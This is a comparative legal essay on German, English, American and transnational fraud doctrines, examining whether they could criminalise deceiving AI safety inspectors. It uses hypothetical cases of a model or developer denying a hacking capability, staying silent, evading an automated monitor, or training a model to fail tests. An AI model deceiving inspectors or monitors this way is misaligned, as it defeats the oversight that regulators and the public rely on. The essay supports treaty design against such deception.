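Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) dealt with such a case in its order *2 BvR 2500/09* of December 2011. The defendants had taken out life insurance, and applied for more, as part of a plan to fake a death and collect the money. The BGH had treated the insurers as poorer as soon as they signed, because they were much more likely to have to pay than they thought.

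The Constitutional Court accepted that a concrete danger of future loss can amount to a present loss. But a mere possibility is not enough, and except in simple and obvious cases the judges must put a figure on the loss and explain it in terms that make economic sense. They may estimate a minimum on a sound basis. The BGH had given no figure and had only suggested that actuaries or accountants could help. It had not worked out how likely the plan was to succeed, and had apparently ignored that the authorities were watching the men closely when they signed. The fraud convictions therefore violated article 103(2) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, under which the state may punish only conduct that a statute has already made criminal.

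Later decisions vary in how strictly they treat the calculation of loss. The BGH quashed convictions involving a supposed loss of more than €170,000 because the trial court had miscalculated it. In another case, the BGH (2012) let a fraud conviction stand even though the trial court had not quantified each loss.

This problem would be extreme under a treaty that required financial loss. The harm from clearing a dangerous model may be a small chance of a very large disaster, and nobody has the statistics to quantify that. Judges who followed the 2011 order would probably have to acquit.

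A prosecutor would also find it hard to present the interference with the inspector's decision as the loss. In *2 BvR 1235/11*, a 2012 decision on the related property offence of breach of trust, the Bundesverfassungsgericht held that judges may not derive a loss mainly from a local council's reduced freedom to decide. French *dol*, by contrast, protects that kind of freedom directly.

### The routing-planner judgment

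German criminal courts are more generous to careless victims. The BGH (2014) upheld the conviction of a businessman whose website offered to plan car journeys. Users entered their names and addresses and clicked a button marked "plan route". The price, €59.95 for three months' access, appeared at the end of a footnote below the button, and on the most common screens of the time people had to scroll down to see it. After the operators sent payment demands, 261 users, ten of whom had paid, filed criminal complaints.

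The BGH treated error as a psychological fact, so it asked what users had actually understood, however obvious the truth might have been to a more careful reader. It rejected some scholars' argument that criminal law should protect only reasonably attentive consumers, which is broadly the standard in European Union rules on unfair commercial practices. That standard would have removed protection from the people who needed it most. The court also found that the businessman had intended to cause a loss even if the subscription was objectively worth its price, because free route planners were easy to find online and these users had no use for a paid one.

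Because German law treats error as a fact about someone's mind, a court has to establish it, which can be difficult. The trial court had heard only three of the 261 users and was not convinced that anyone had been fooled, so it convicted the businessman only of attempted fraud and gave him a suspended two-year sentence. The BGH remarked that the trial court seemed unaware of the simpler methods of proof that case law allows for mass transactions. A year earlier, the BGH's *Betrug gegenüber einer Vielzahl von Personen* (2013) had addressed the same difficulty in a case with more than 50,000 alleged victims, each of whom had lost less than €50.

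Section 263 also punishes attempts, so a lie that fools nobody can still be a crime. For an attempt, the prosecutor needs to prove only what the defendant did and intended, which makes attempted fraud similar to a conduct-based definition. But the defendant must still have intended someone to lose money.

### Computer fraud and the need for a human victim

Section 263 presupposes a human victim. The usual reason, which Heinrich (2024) gives in *Computerbetrug, § 263a StGB*, is that only people can be in error, not data-processing systems. An error is a false belief, and on this view a computer has no beliefs.

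Using a computer to deceive people can still be ordinary fraud. The BGH (2014) applied the offence to "ping" calls, in which a computer rings mobile phones once and hangs up so that their owners will call back an expensive number. The people who called back were the ones in error, so it made no difference that a machine had dialled.

When a machine receives the false information, prosecutors need a different offence. Legislators created computer fraud, section 263a, in an act of May 1986 that Altenhain describes as the beginning of German computer criminal law. The offence replaces deception and error with influence on the result of a data-processing operation. TU Dresden's *§ 263a StGB*, a set of teaching notes, lists four ways to exert that influence: manipulating the program, feeding it incorrect or incomplete data, using data without authority, and interfering with the process in some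 other way. The other elements of fraud still apply, including the financial loss and the aim of enrichment. Treaty rules on computer fraud follow a similar pattern, but English legislators extended their general rule on false statements to those made to machines.

Section 263a is useful where software has taken over work from officials. German courts issue payment orders through an automated procedure in which a computer processes the creditor's application instead of a court officer. Lawyers had long argued about whether a court officer who was not supposed to check the claim could be in error about it. *Computerbetrug im automatisierten Mahnverfahren*, a case note, discusses a BGH decision of November 2013 on an application in the automated procedure based on an invented debt. The BGH held that the applicant had used incorrect data and so came within section 263a.

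The offence of computer fraud still has gaps. In September 2024 the higher regional court in Braunschweig held that someone who transfers another person's cryptocurrency without permission commits no crime by making the transfer. Nadeborn and Raedecke (2025), in *Strafbarkeitslücke beim Kryptodiebstahl*, agree that neither computer fraud nor the document offences cover the transfer, though the thief may have committed a separate crime by obtaining the keys. Because the German constitution bars judges from filling such a gap by analogy, drafters who want to protect automated monitors have to describe the prohibited conduct accurately from the start.

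### Why legislators created subsidy, investment and credit fraud

By 1975 the federal government had concluded that section 263 was failing to protect public money. The explanation of its bill, in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 7/3441*, describes schemes for obtaining subsidies. Exporters collected a subsidy for shipping butter out of the European Economic Community, had the butter turned into mayonnaise, brought the mayonnaise back, separated out the butter and exported it for a second subsidy. Other firms might open a branch in a poor border region to qualify for aid while planning to produce everything elsewhere. In such cases it could be hard to say whether anyone had lied to the authority.

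Proving an error was also difficult. The courts had made it easier by accepting an official's general feeling that all was well as an error, but this didn't help when nobody checked the individual conditions or when data-processing equipment did the checking. The government thought the long causal chain in section 263 suited individual transactions but failed in mass administration. An AI regulator that leaves most of its checking to software would have a similar problem.

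Parliament responded in 1976 with section 264, on subsidy fraud. A person commits it by giving the authority incorrect or incomplete particulars that are relevant to the subsidy and favourable to himself or someone else, or by withholding relevant facts that subsidy law requires him to disclose. The criminal law professor Jäger points out that the offence is complete with the deception, even if the authority sees through it. The offender need not aim at enrichment. The BGH's *Schaden beim Subventionsbetrug* (2024) confirms that loss is unnecessary too, and describes section 264 as a mere endangerment offence, which punishes conduct for the risk it creates.

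Subsidy fraud does not require intent. An applicant who acts recklessly, which in German law means very carelessly, faces up to three years in prison, compared with five for intentional fraud. But an applicant who voluntarily prevents the subsidy from being granted goes unpunished. A similar rule for AI would give developers a reason to correct a false safety file before the model's release.

The same act introduced credit fraud, now section 265b, for businesses that submit false or incomplete documents about their finances when applying for a loan. Section 264a covers investment fraud by people who make false favourable statements or conceal unfavourable facts in a prospectus or similar document that reaches a considerable number of investors. Both offences require intent and carry up to three years in prison. A person can be convicted even if the lender refuses the loan, or if no investor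 is fooled or loses anything.

The government's case for a new offence of credit fraud started from problems of proof. A borrower who had lied about his accounts could always claim that he had expected business to improve, and prosecutors could rarely disprove it. But the government also conceded in the bill that difficulties of proof cannot justify a new offence by themselves, and that the conduct has to deserve punishment in its own right. It thought credit fraud did, because a bad loan endangers many people besides the lender. Suppliers and other creditors see that the borrower has money and trust him as well, and a large enough collapse can shake confidence in the whole economy.

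That reasoning applies well to AI inspections, where a wrong decision also endangers outsiders. Hefendehl reports the prevailing view that sections 264a and 265b protect the functioning of the capital market and the credit system as well as individual assets. A treaty could similarly protect the inspection system itself.

### Whether these offences reach too far

Benthin (2010), in *Subventionspolitik und Subventionskriminalität*, argues that section 264 has no place in a rational criminal law. An applicant can be guilty even if nobody was misled, the state lost nothing and he would have received the subsidy if he had answered correctly. Once prosecutors prove a reckless misstatement, his lawyers can usually do little more than ask for a lighter sentence. Other critics say some of the recklessness rules punish people on mere suspicion.

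Benthin would use the ordinary fraud offence against deliberate attacks on public money. For other cases, she would rely on clearer rules, audits, publication of who receives what, repayment with a surcharge, and blacklists. Section 264 seems to have led to few convictions. She cites figures for 2007, when police recorded 847 cases with a claimed loss of more than €116 million and courts convicted 198 people, mostly imposing fines. *Schutz von endlichen staatlichen Kontingenten*, from Universität Freiburg, reports that police counted 3,678 suspected cases in 2023 and notes a marked rise in connection with Covid emergency aid.

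Her alternatives are more convincing for subsidies, which a company can repay with interest, than for dangerous models. Her point about the applicant who was entitled to the money is harder to answer. A developer who gets a trivial figure wrong in the file for a harmless model should not face prison, so an offence modelled on section 264 would need a strict materiality test.

German courts have limited the offence of subsidy fraud by reading "relevant to a subsidy" narrowly. A fact qualifies if a statute, or an authority acting under one, has designated it as relevant, or if the grant legally depends on it. The Federal Court of Justice (BGH 2018) required the designation to be clear and unmistakable, so an authority cannot use a standard phrase to declare everything on the form relevant. The court read the term narrowly again in a case about Covid emergency aid (BGH 2023).

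The definition of a subsidy also excludes some public payments. In the BGH's *Strafrechtliche Einordnung der unberechtigten Erlangung von Kurzarbeitergeld in der Pandemie* (2026), the defendant claimed wage support for employees who did not exist or were working as usual, and received about €1.54 million from 60 applications. The trial court convicted him of subsidy fraud, but the BGH held that the support was a social benefit for the employees, not a subsidy. Section 263 applies again whenever the special offence does not, so the BGH changed the conviction to ordinary fraud. His five-year sentence stood because the two offences carry the same range of penalties.

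Courts can more easily read section 264 narrowly because they can fall back on section 263. A treaty offence that covered only listed facts would have no such fallback, because a lie about an unlisted capability would rarely cause the financial loss that section 263 requires.

### Avoiding a contract under section 123 of the Civil Code

The closest German equivalent to *dol* is section 123 of the Civil Code (BGB). Someone who accepts an offer because of fraudulent deception can avoid the contract, normally within a year of discovering the truth, even if they lost nothing by it. The man who paid €500 for copied rims worth €500 could return them and recover his money, although the seller had not committed criminal fraud. The trial court in the routing-planner case also regarded the users' contracts as voidable.

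Civil courts are also more willing than criminal courts to find a duty to disclose, particularly where one side can expect in good faith to be told about a decisive fact. They treat a seller as fraudulent if he makes a claim "into the blue", with no factual basis for it. On that approach, a developer who had never tested whether a model could break into networks, but assured an inspector that it could not, could not defend himself by saying that he had believed it.

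Avoidance, like French nullity, cannot undo an official approval, because an approval is not a contract. German administrative law does let an authority withdraw an unlawful approval, and a company that obtained it by giving substantially incorrect or incomplete information cannot claim compensation for having relied on it.

### Sections 263, 263a and 264 in the inspection example

As with French law, we assume that the developer is responsible for what its model told the inspector. We also assume that the developer knew about the dangerous capability. Section 264 does not apply as written, because permission to release a model is not a subsidy. The last column therefore shows what the result would be if the section covered approvals instead of subsidies.

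| Variant | Fraud (263) | Computer fraud (263a) | Section 264, adapted to approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: false denial, inspector believes it | No, nobody loses money | No, a person decides | Yes |
| B: silence, inspector never asks | No, nobody loses money | No, a person decides | Yes, if the particulars were incomplete or the law required disclosure |
| C: false denial, inspector not fooled | No, not even an attempt | No, a person decides | Yes |
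| D: false answer to an automated monitor | No, nobody loses money | No, nobody loses money | Yes, if the monitor is part of the approval procedure |

Even variant A is not fraud under section 263. The inspector gives permission but does not hand over anyone's assets. The developer hopes to profit, but its income will come from customers who get the product they paid for. If the model later broke into a hospital's network and caused millions of euros of damage, the developer's gain still would not come from the hospital's loss, and the inspector would never have had any power over the hospital's money. Variant C is not attempted fraud either, unless the developer intended somebody to lose money in a way that enriched the developer or a third party.

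Computer fraud under section 263a nearly covers variant D. The model's false answer is incorrect data, and it influences the result of a data-processing operation. Only the property elements, the loss and the aim of enrichment, are missing. A treaty could therefore borrow section 263a's description of the conduct and leave those elements out.

The adapted section 264 removes the difference between A and C, because the false statement is enough. It also avoids the question of whether a monitor can hold a false belief, because no one has to be misled. But it protects only the authority and others involved in the procedure. A model that misled its developer's internal monitor would fall outside the offence, as would the developer, unless the false result went into the application.

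A developer that did not know about the capability, but suspected it and chose not to check, would probably be reckless under section 264 and might even have had conditional intent. If the developer had tested the model carefully and had no reason for suspicion, it would commit no offence.

For environmental offences, section 330d of the German Criminal Code treats an operator who obtained a permit with incorrect or incomplete information as having acted without one. Under an equivalent rule for AI, a developer that released a model after obtaining approval with a false safety file would be in the same position as one that had never applied.

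## Common-law deceit and the statutes that widened it

The British Parliament created one general fraud offence, while German legislators added special offences alongside criminal fraud. Since January 2007, a person in England, Wales or Northern Ireland can commit fraud by making a false statement that nobody believes, or by entering one into a machine. The older civil wrong of deceit, which judges developed case by case, still requires a victim who acted on the statement and lost money. English and American courts have long punished agreements to deceive public officials so that they fail to do their jobs, and those cases come closest to a ban on deceiving AI inspectors.

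### The elements of deceit

Deceit has five elements: a false statement, scienter, materiality, reliance and loss. Scienter means that the speaker knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true.

American lawyers usually start from section 525 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. Under this section, someone who fraudulently misrepresents a fact, opinion, intention or point of law must pay for the money another person loses by justifiably relying on it. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practitioners, published the Restatement in the 1970s. The Restatement summarizes case law and is not legislation, but many state courts follow it.

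The leading case on scienter is *Derry v Peek* (1889), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. A Plymouth tramway company had told investors that it had the right to use steam power, but it first needed the consent of the Board of Trade, a government department. The directors assumed that this was a formality. The Board refused consent for most of the line, and the company collapsed. Sir Henry Peek, who had bought shares relying on the prospectus, sued the directors and lost because they had honestly believed what they wrote.

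In *Derry v Peek*, Lord Herschell defined fraud as a false statement that the speaker makes knowingly, without believing it, or without caring whether it is true. Carelessness can be evidence of fraud, but an honest belief is a complete defence even if the speaker had no good reason for it. Herschell added that people who purposely avoid finding out the truth have no honest belief.

"Reckless" therefore means something different in English law than in translations of German law. A very careless applicant can commit German subsidy fraud while believing every word on the form. Under the law of deceit, a developer that sincerely but foolishly trusted its model would not be liable, while one that suspected a dangerous capability and decided not to test for it would be.

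Parliament thought this rule too lenient for company prospectuses, and the following year the Directors Liability Act 1890 made directors compensate investors for untrue statements unless they had reasonable grounds to believe them. A treaty could do the same for safety files by making developers show the grounds for their claims, at least where the consequence is a refused approval rather than prison.

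Under section 538 of the Restatement, a statement is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it in deciding what to do, or if the speaker knows or has reason to know that this particular recipient is likely to think it important. An AI regulator could therefore make statements about an obscure capability material by telling developers that it considers the capability important. It could also abuse the rule by announcing that it considers everything important. German courts stopped authorities from doing this with subsidy forms.

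The victim must then rely on the statement. In *Horsfall v Thomas* (1862), the maker of a cannon had hidden a weak spot with a metal plug, and the gun later burst. The buyer had never examined it, so the plug had not influenced him and his claim of fraud failed. But under the Restatement, a buyer's reliance can be justified even if an investigation would have revealed the truth, unless the buyer knew the statement was false or its falsity was obvious. French law similarly protects careless victims of fraud.

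Deceit also requires loss, because the claimant is asking for compensation. In the House of Lords, Lord Halsbury repeated an old saying that neither fraud without damage nor damage without fraud gives rise to a claim. Most American courts have not required financial loss when a buyer instead asks them to rescind the contract, which means cancelling it and returning both sides to where they started. Rescission is therefore a better common-law counterpart to French *dol* than deceit is.

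### When silence counts as a false statement

The common law starts from the rule that silence is not fraud. *Culpa in Contrahendo, Bargaining in Good Faith, and Freedom of Contract* (Kessler and Fine, 1964), a comparison of German and American law, describes parties to a common-law negotiation as dealing at arm's length. Writers on American contract law had generally limited a duty to negotiate in good faith to fiduciary relationships, in which one person must put another's interests first, as a trustee does. A German negotiator, by contrast, must disclose facts that are clearly important to the other side if he knows the other side cannot discover them. Kessler and Fine doubted that the gap was as wide as it seemed, because common-law doctrines such as negligence and misrepresentation serve many of the same purposes.

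Cicero's grain merchant had a real-life counterpart in Organ, a New Orleans merchant who learned in 1815, before most of the city, that the war with Britain was over. He bought 111 hogsheads of tobacco, and the price rose by 30 to 50 per cent when the news spread. The seller had asked him whether there was any news that might affect the price, and Organ apparently said nothing. In *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), the US Supreme Court held that he had no duty to share what he knew. It still ordered a new trial, because a jury should have decided whether he had done anything to mislead the seller.

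Sections 550 and 551 of the Restatement set out the exceptions. One covers half-truths, requiring people who choose to speak to say enough to keep their words from misleading. In an English case of 1886, a seller's solicitor told a buyer that he knew of no restrictions on the use of some land, which was true only because he had not read the deeds. An engineer who tells an inspector that she knows of no hacking ability in an AI system, without adding that nobody has tested for it, would mislead in much the same way.

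Active concealment is another exception. In 1813 an English court found against the seller of a ship because the captain had moved her before the sale from dry land, where anyone could see her rotten hull and broken keel, into the water. Training a model to fail an inspector's test, or deleting the results of an earlier test, would be a fair modern equivalent.

A duty to speak also arises when a true statement becomes false. In January 1934 a doctor who was selling his practice said, correctly, that it brought in £2,000 a year. He then fell ill and lost patients, and by the time the buyer signed in May, the practice was earning almost nothing. The Court of Appeal rescinded the sale because the doctor should have told the buyer about the change. This exception may matter more for AI than for sales like this one, because developers often keep training a model after they have described it to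 an inspector.

Fiduciaries must volunteer what the other person is entitled to know, and section 551 extends this duty to similar relationships of trust. It also requires a party to disclose facts basic to a transaction if that party knows that the other is mistaken about them and would reasonably expect to be told, given their relationship or the customs of the trade.

This last rule comes close to the French rule on deliberate silence, but a French judge can begin with whether the silent party meant to hide a decisive fact, while an American judge applying section 551 must first find a duty to disclose it. Under section 551, the outcome of variant B of the inspection example may therefore depend on a duty that the model's developer and the inspector never discussed.

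### The Fraud Act 2006

Until 2007, English prosecutors had eight statutory offences of deception, such as obtaining property or services by deception. They had to prove that someone had believed a lie and that the belief had produced the benefit. This was difficult with payment cards, because a shop assistant usually wants to know only whether the card company will pay, and may have no belief about whether the customer is entitled to use the card. The problem was worse with machines. The Law Commission's *Fraud* (2002), a report by the official law-reform body for England and Wales, noted that obtaining a service by giving false information to a computer might not be an offence at all.

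The Law Commission also rejected the idea that a crime could depend mainly on proof of dishonesty. One objection it discussed was that people need fair warning of what the law forbids. A treaty that simply required states to prohibit "dishonest" AI would be open to the same objection.

The UK Parliament's *Fraud Act 2006* instead defines three ways of committing a single offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years. Two of them matter here, false representation and failure to disclose. (The third is abuse of a position in which someone is expected to safeguard another person's financial interests.)

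Under section 2 of the *Fraud Act 2006*, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation with the intention of making a gain or causing someone a loss or a risk of loss. An untrue or misleading statement counts as false only if the person making it knows that it is, or might be, untrue or misleading. The offence is complete when the person makes the representation, and the Home Office's explanatory notes to the Act confirm that no gain or loss need follow. In their example of someone who misuses a credit card in a shop, it does not matter whether the merchant is deceived.

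The statute thus changed English criminal fraud from a result-based offence into a conduct-based one. Prosecutors still have to prove what the defendant knew and intended, but no longer that anyone was deceived. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Fraud Act 2006*, the charge should focus on the false representation.

Under section 2(5), a person can make a representation by submitting it to a "system or device designed to receive, convey or respond to communications", whether or not a human is involved. The Law Commission had thought such a clause unnecessary, but the government added it, mainly for cases such as a customer typing a number into a chip-and-PIN terminal. The government worded it broadly because it would be artificial to treat a false statement differently just because only software received it. German law needed a separate offence of computer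 fraud to deal with the same problem.

An automated monitor that reads a model's answers fits the wording of section 2(5) quite well. A monitor that measures activity inside the model is a harder case, because a pattern of internal activity is not obviously a communication, or something that anyone has "submitted". Treaty drafters who borrowed this clause would need to say whether it covers tampering with such measurements.

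Section 3 covers someone who dishonestly fails to disclose information he has a legal duty to disclose, with the same intention of gain or loss. The duty can come from a statute, a contract, a trade custom, a fiduciary relationship or a transaction of "utmost good faith", such as insurance. The Home Office's example is a person who hides a heart condition when applying for life insurance. The Law Commission had also wanted to cover some information that one person trusts another to disclose, even without a legal duty, but Parliament left that out. French legislators made the opposite choice on a similar question about *dol*.

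The element of dishonesty would be difficult to use in an international ban. Since the UK Supreme Court's 2017 decision in Ivey v Genting Casinos, juries in England first establish what the defendant knew or believed, then decide whether the conduct was dishonest by the standards of ordinary decent people. Those standards may vary between countries, and a common definition is supposed to avoid such variation.

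Section 5 limits "gain" and "loss" to money or other property, although gain includes keeping what one already has. A company that lies to a regulator so that it can sell its model intends to gain money, but a university laboratory that lies so that it can publish its model for free might not, even if the model is just as dangerous. A treaty could copy sections 2 and 3 but replace the intention to gain or cause loss with an intention to influence an overseer's decision.

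### Fraud on public functions

Older English fraud law was in one respect wider than the 2006 statute. In *Welham v Director of Public Prosecutions* (1960), a sales manager had helped to produce false hire-purchase documents, on which finance companies advanced money. He said he had never meant to cause the companies any loss and thought the documents were meant to get round the government's credit limits by misleading the authority that enforced them. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for using forged documents with intent to defraud, because intent to defraud does not have to involve economic loss.

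In *Welham*, Lord Denning distinguished deceiving from defrauding. To deceive people is to make them believe something, while to defraud them is to use deceit to make them act, or not act. He found support in an 1849 case about a sailor who had used a forged certificate to qualify as a ship's master. The case note *Prejudice as a Test of Intent to Defraud* observes that the ruling in *Welham* went against current academic opinion, but the sailor's case shows why the judges took the wider view of fraud. Although the examiners had lost no money, they had been about to put an unqualified man in charge of a ship.

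*Welham* concerned forgery, but courts extended its definition of fraud to conspiracy to defraud, a judge-made crime in which two or more people agree to defraud someone. The House of Lords discussed the crime's limits in two cases decided on 20 November 1974, *Scott v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* and *Director of Public Prosecutions v Withers*. On the view expressed in those cases, conspirators against a private person must intend to cause economic loss, but conspirators against someone who performs public duties need only intend to make that person act contrary to those duties.

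Later judges relaxed the first half of this. In *Wai Yu-tsang v The Queen* (1991), the chief accountant of a Hong Kong bank had helped to hide that some very large cheques had bounced. He said he was following instructions meant to prevent a run on the bank. The Privy Council in London, then Hong Kong's final court of appeal, held that his motive was irrelevant. It was enough if the conspirators realised the deception might put the victim's economic interests at risk. A developer that hid a dangerous capability to avoid a public panic would have the same difficulty defending itself.

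Hong Kong also provides a close parallel to deceiving AI inspectors. According to a paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council, prosecutors in two cases charged defendants with defrauding the Securities and Futures Commission, the city's market regulator. The defendants were acquitted of those charges, but the paper maintains that prosecutors had a proper legal basis for bringing them.

Two people can commit conspiracy to defraud by agreeing to do something that either could lawfully do alone, which the Law Commission called an indefensible anomaly. The Commission wanted to abolish the offence, but it survived because most people who responded to the government on the point said prosecutors needed it for the largest cases. A treaty should not copy this anomaly, because one engineer who falsifies a safety file can do as much damage as two.

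American law protects government functions through a statute on conspiracy to defraud the United States, now section 371 of the federal criminal code. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hammerschmidt v. United States* (1924) concerned thirteen people convicted after circulating handbills that urged men not to register for military service. Chief Justice Taft wrote that defrauding the government includes obstructing one of its lawful functions "by deceit, craft or trickery, or at least by means that are dishonest". The government need not lose any money. In an earlier case, a government statistician had allegedly agreed to leak and falsify reports on the cotton crop. That was enough because it would have made the reports largely worthless to the public.

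The thirteen defendants nevertheless won. They had openly told people to disobey the law, and the court held that open defiance is not fraud, even when it obstructs the government. Negotiators should keep this distinction. A model that refuses to answer an inspector's questions has not misled anyone, though it may be unacceptable for other reasons and the inspector could reasonably withhold approval. If a treaty counted refusals as deception, developers would have a reason to train models to give some answer, even a poor one.

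Section 1001 of the same code is simpler and does not require a conspiracy. In matters within the federal government's jurisdiction, it punishes anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement or conceals a material fact by a trick or scheme. The statement must be capable of influencing an official decision, but it need not actually influence one. Of the common-law rules discussed here, this one probably needs the least change to serve as a model for a ban.

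### *Kousisis* and the German loss rule

In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether ordinary fraud requires loss. A painting company had won contracts to restore a bridge and a railway station in Philadelphia. The contracts required it to give some of the work to a disadvantaged business, and it promised to buy about $6.4 million of paint supplies from one. But that firm only passed invoices along and kept a small fee. The state's transport department was satisfied with the painting, and the company made a gross profit of more than $20 million.

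The company argued that the department had got what it paid for. The court upheld the convictions for wire fraud, a federal crime that covers schemes to obtain money or property by false statements sent electronically, because a person still obtains money when he gives something of equal value in return. Nine federal appeal courts had previously split four to five on this question.

Suppose the department had paid $10 million for painting worth $10 million. A German court would normally compare the two amounts first and find no loss, which would rule out completed fraud unless one of the exceptions applied. The American court treats the payment itself as the injury, because the department would not have made it without the lie. In one of the old cases it cites, a man in Maine traded a horse he falsely called "the Charley" for a colt and five dollars, and it was no defense that his horse was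 supposedly just as good.

Without a loss requirement, courts have to use materiality to separate fraud from trivial lies. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, warned that the majority's approach could turn prosecutors and courts into "morality police" who punish harmless lies, as Howe reported for SCOTUSblog. The majority replied that materiality is a demanding test, but it left open which version to use. The defendants favoured the general test from the Restatement, while the government argued for a narrower one, under which a lie is material only if it went to the very essence of the bargain. A treaty that dropped the loss requirement would have to specify a test, or its courts would face the same dispute.

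*Kousisis* would not help a deceived AI inspector much, however. The fraudster must still seek someone's money or property, and the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that a government licence is not the government's property. Tricking a regulator into granting one is therefore not wire fraud, although it may violate section 371 or section 1001. The ruling would apply if a government department bought a model after the developer had lied about its safety, even if the model was worth the full price.

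### Deceit, the Fraud Act and the public-function cases in the inspection example

As before, the table assumes that the developer knew about the capability and is responsible for what its model told the inspector. It also assumes that the inspector works for a public regulator, which is a federal agency in the American rows.

| Rule | A: inspector believes the denial | B: silence, inspector never asks | C: inspector not fooled | D: answer goes to an automated monitor |
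|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceit | No, nobody loses money | No, nobody loses money | No, there is no reliance or loss | No, nobody loses money |
| Fraud Act 2006 | Yes, if the developer sought a financial gain | Only with a legal duty to disclose | Same as A | Same as A |
| Conspiracy to defraud (England) | Yes, if two or more people agreed to it | Probably, if they agreed to hide it | Yes, the agreement is enough | Probably, if officials rely on the monitor |
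| Section 371 (US) | Yes, if two or more people agreed to it | Possibly, if they used dishonest means | Yes, once someone acts on the agreement | Probably, if the monitor serves an official function |
| Section 1001 (US) | Yes | Generally only with a duty to disclose | Yes | Yes, if the monitor belongs to the agency's process |

A deceit claim fails in every variant. Even if the model later broke into a hospital's network, the hospital would struggle to bring a claim, because the developer had not made the statement to the hospital or meant the hospital to rely on it.

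The Fraud Act can cover variant A, but German criminal fraud does not. German prosecutors must show a gain that corresponds to somebody's loss, whereas English law requires only an intention to make a gain or cause a loss. The developer's lawyers would argue that the company made its false statement to gain an approval, and that the sales revenue would come later, from satisfied customers. A jury might well reject that argument if the company wanted the approval only so that it could sell the model.

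In variant B, an English prosecutor could also try to argue that the developer's silence amounted to a representation. A representation can be implied, so a developer that submits a safety file might be implying that the file leaves out nothing important. The German bookmakers' solution of asking for an express declaration would work here too, and the court would not have to decide what the file implied.

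The public-function rules protect officials, so they would normally not cover a model that misled only its own developer's staff. They might not cover one that misled a private testing company either, unless the law had given that company a public role. Much AI testing takes place inside the companies that build the models, and a regulator who relies on the results can be misled long before anyone fills in an official form. A treaty based on *Hammerschmidt* or section 1001 would therefore need to protect that internal testing expressly.

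## Shared contract principles and the Chinese, Russian and Indian codes

Lawyers drafting common contract rules for international trade have already had to define fraud in terms that English, French and German judges could all use, and the three definitions they wrote are very similar. Under each, a party can avoid (cancel) a contract if the other side obtained that party's agreement by a fraudulent statement or by fraudulently withholding information that fair dealing required it to disclose. The Russian Civil Code has almost the same rule. Chinese and Indian law also treat lies as fraud, but whether silence counts depends more on a duty to speak.

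### Three versions of one formula

The UNIDROIT Principles of International Commercial Contracts come from an intergovernmental institute in Rome that works to harmonise private law. A commission of academics that began in 1982, led by the Danish professor Ole Lando, wrote the Principles of European Contract Law (PECL). A later group reused much of PECL in its model rules, the *Draft Common Frame of Reference* (DCFR), edited by von Bar, Clive and Schulte-Nölke (2009).

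These texts bind nobody unless the parties to a contract choose them, an arbitrator applies them or a legislature copies them. Estonian legislators, for example, drew on the UNIDROIT Principles, PECL and the Dutch Civil Code for a law that took effect in 2002, as Saare, Sein and Simovart (2007) explain in *Differentiation of Mistake and Fraud as Grounds for Rescission of Transaction*.

Article 3.2.5 of the current UNIDROIT Principles (2016; article 3.8 before 2010) covers fraudulent representations by "language or practices" and the fraudulent non-disclosure of circumstances that a party should have disclosed under "reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing". For disclosure, article 4:107 of the Principles of European Contract Law and article II.-7:205 of the Draft Common Frame of Reference instead use the standard of "good faith and fair dealing". In all three, the fraud must have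 led the other party to make the contract.

Parties who adopt the UNIDROIT Principles can exclude most of the rules, but not the one on fraud. A treaty on AI deception would need a similar provision. Otherwise a developer could refuse inspectors access to its model until they waived the right to complain about what it told them.

### No loss and no separate test of materiality

Under the UNIDROIT Principles, a party who wants to escape a contract because of an ordinary mistake must show that a reasonable person who knew the truth would have refused the contract or insisted on materially different terms, and gross negligence defeats the claim. According to UNIDROIT's official comments, these conditions do not apply to fraud because fraud is so reprehensible. According to Martens, PECL also has no materiality requirement for fraud, and it is enough that the victim would not have made the contract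 without the deception.

A lie about something fairly minor can therefore undo a contract if the victim would not have agreed without it. That rule is acceptable when it only releases the victim from the contract, but it would be too broad for a criminal offence.

None of the three texts requires financial loss. UNIDROIT's comments come closest, because they describe fraud as an attempt to mislead someone and so "gain an advantage to the detriment of the other party". This describes the deceiver's aim, so the victim need not have lost anything. But a developer could still argue that it wanted its model on the market and meant the regulator no harm. Saare and colleagues reject any need for intent to harm in Estonian law, where the deceiver need only have wanted the other party to enter the transaction. The Estonian rule would suit inspections better.

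### Statements made without knowing whether they are true

The texts are less consistent about a person who makes a claim without knowing whether it is true. PECL calls a statement or silence fraudulent if the party "intended to deceive". The DCFR requires that the party know or believe the statement is false and intend to cause a mistake. The UNIDROIT article does not define "fraudulent".

Martens thinks PECL's definition of fraud is too narrow, since recklessness is now usually enough in European legal systems, and he reads the UNIDROIT article as leaving room for it. But UNIDROIT's comments refer to intention. Saare and colleagues read PECL's comments as accepting even negligence, despite the wording of the article. Since specialists disagree about what these short texts mean, a treaty that left the required state of mind to its commentary would probably be interpreted in several ways.

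Later drafters have addressed recklessness more explicitly. Trans-Lex's *Right to avoid the contract for fraudulent misrepresentation* (2016), part of a University of Cologne collection of transnational commercial rules, largely follows the DCFR's wording but adds statements made "recklessly as to whether it is true or false". The CISG Advisory Council's *Opinion No 23*, on the United Nations convention on sales of goods, includes a person who gives incorrect information while aware that they do not know whether it is correct. That person must also have intended to deceive the other party or known that the other party might be deceived and gone ahead anyway.

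A German court applied the rule against claims made "into the blue" to the sale of a used Mercedes. The five-year-old car had been restored after a serious crash, but the buyer could prove only that the dealer knew about extensive repainting. The court found fraud, reasoning that nobody repaints a good five-year-old car for no reason, so the dealer must at least have suspected an accident. Saare and colleagues think an Estonian court would have needed separate proof of an intention to deceive, and they prefer the German result.

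The Advisory Council's wording would cover an AI developer in the dealer's position, such as one that ignored its model's unexpected success in a hacking exercise and then vouched for the model's safety. It would not make every careless mistake fraud.

### What good faith requires a party to disclose

PECL and the DCFR list the same four factors for deciding whether a party should have disclosed something:

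- whether it had special expertise;
- what it cost that party to acquire the information;
- whether the other party could reasonably have obtained it;
- how important it apparently was to the other party.

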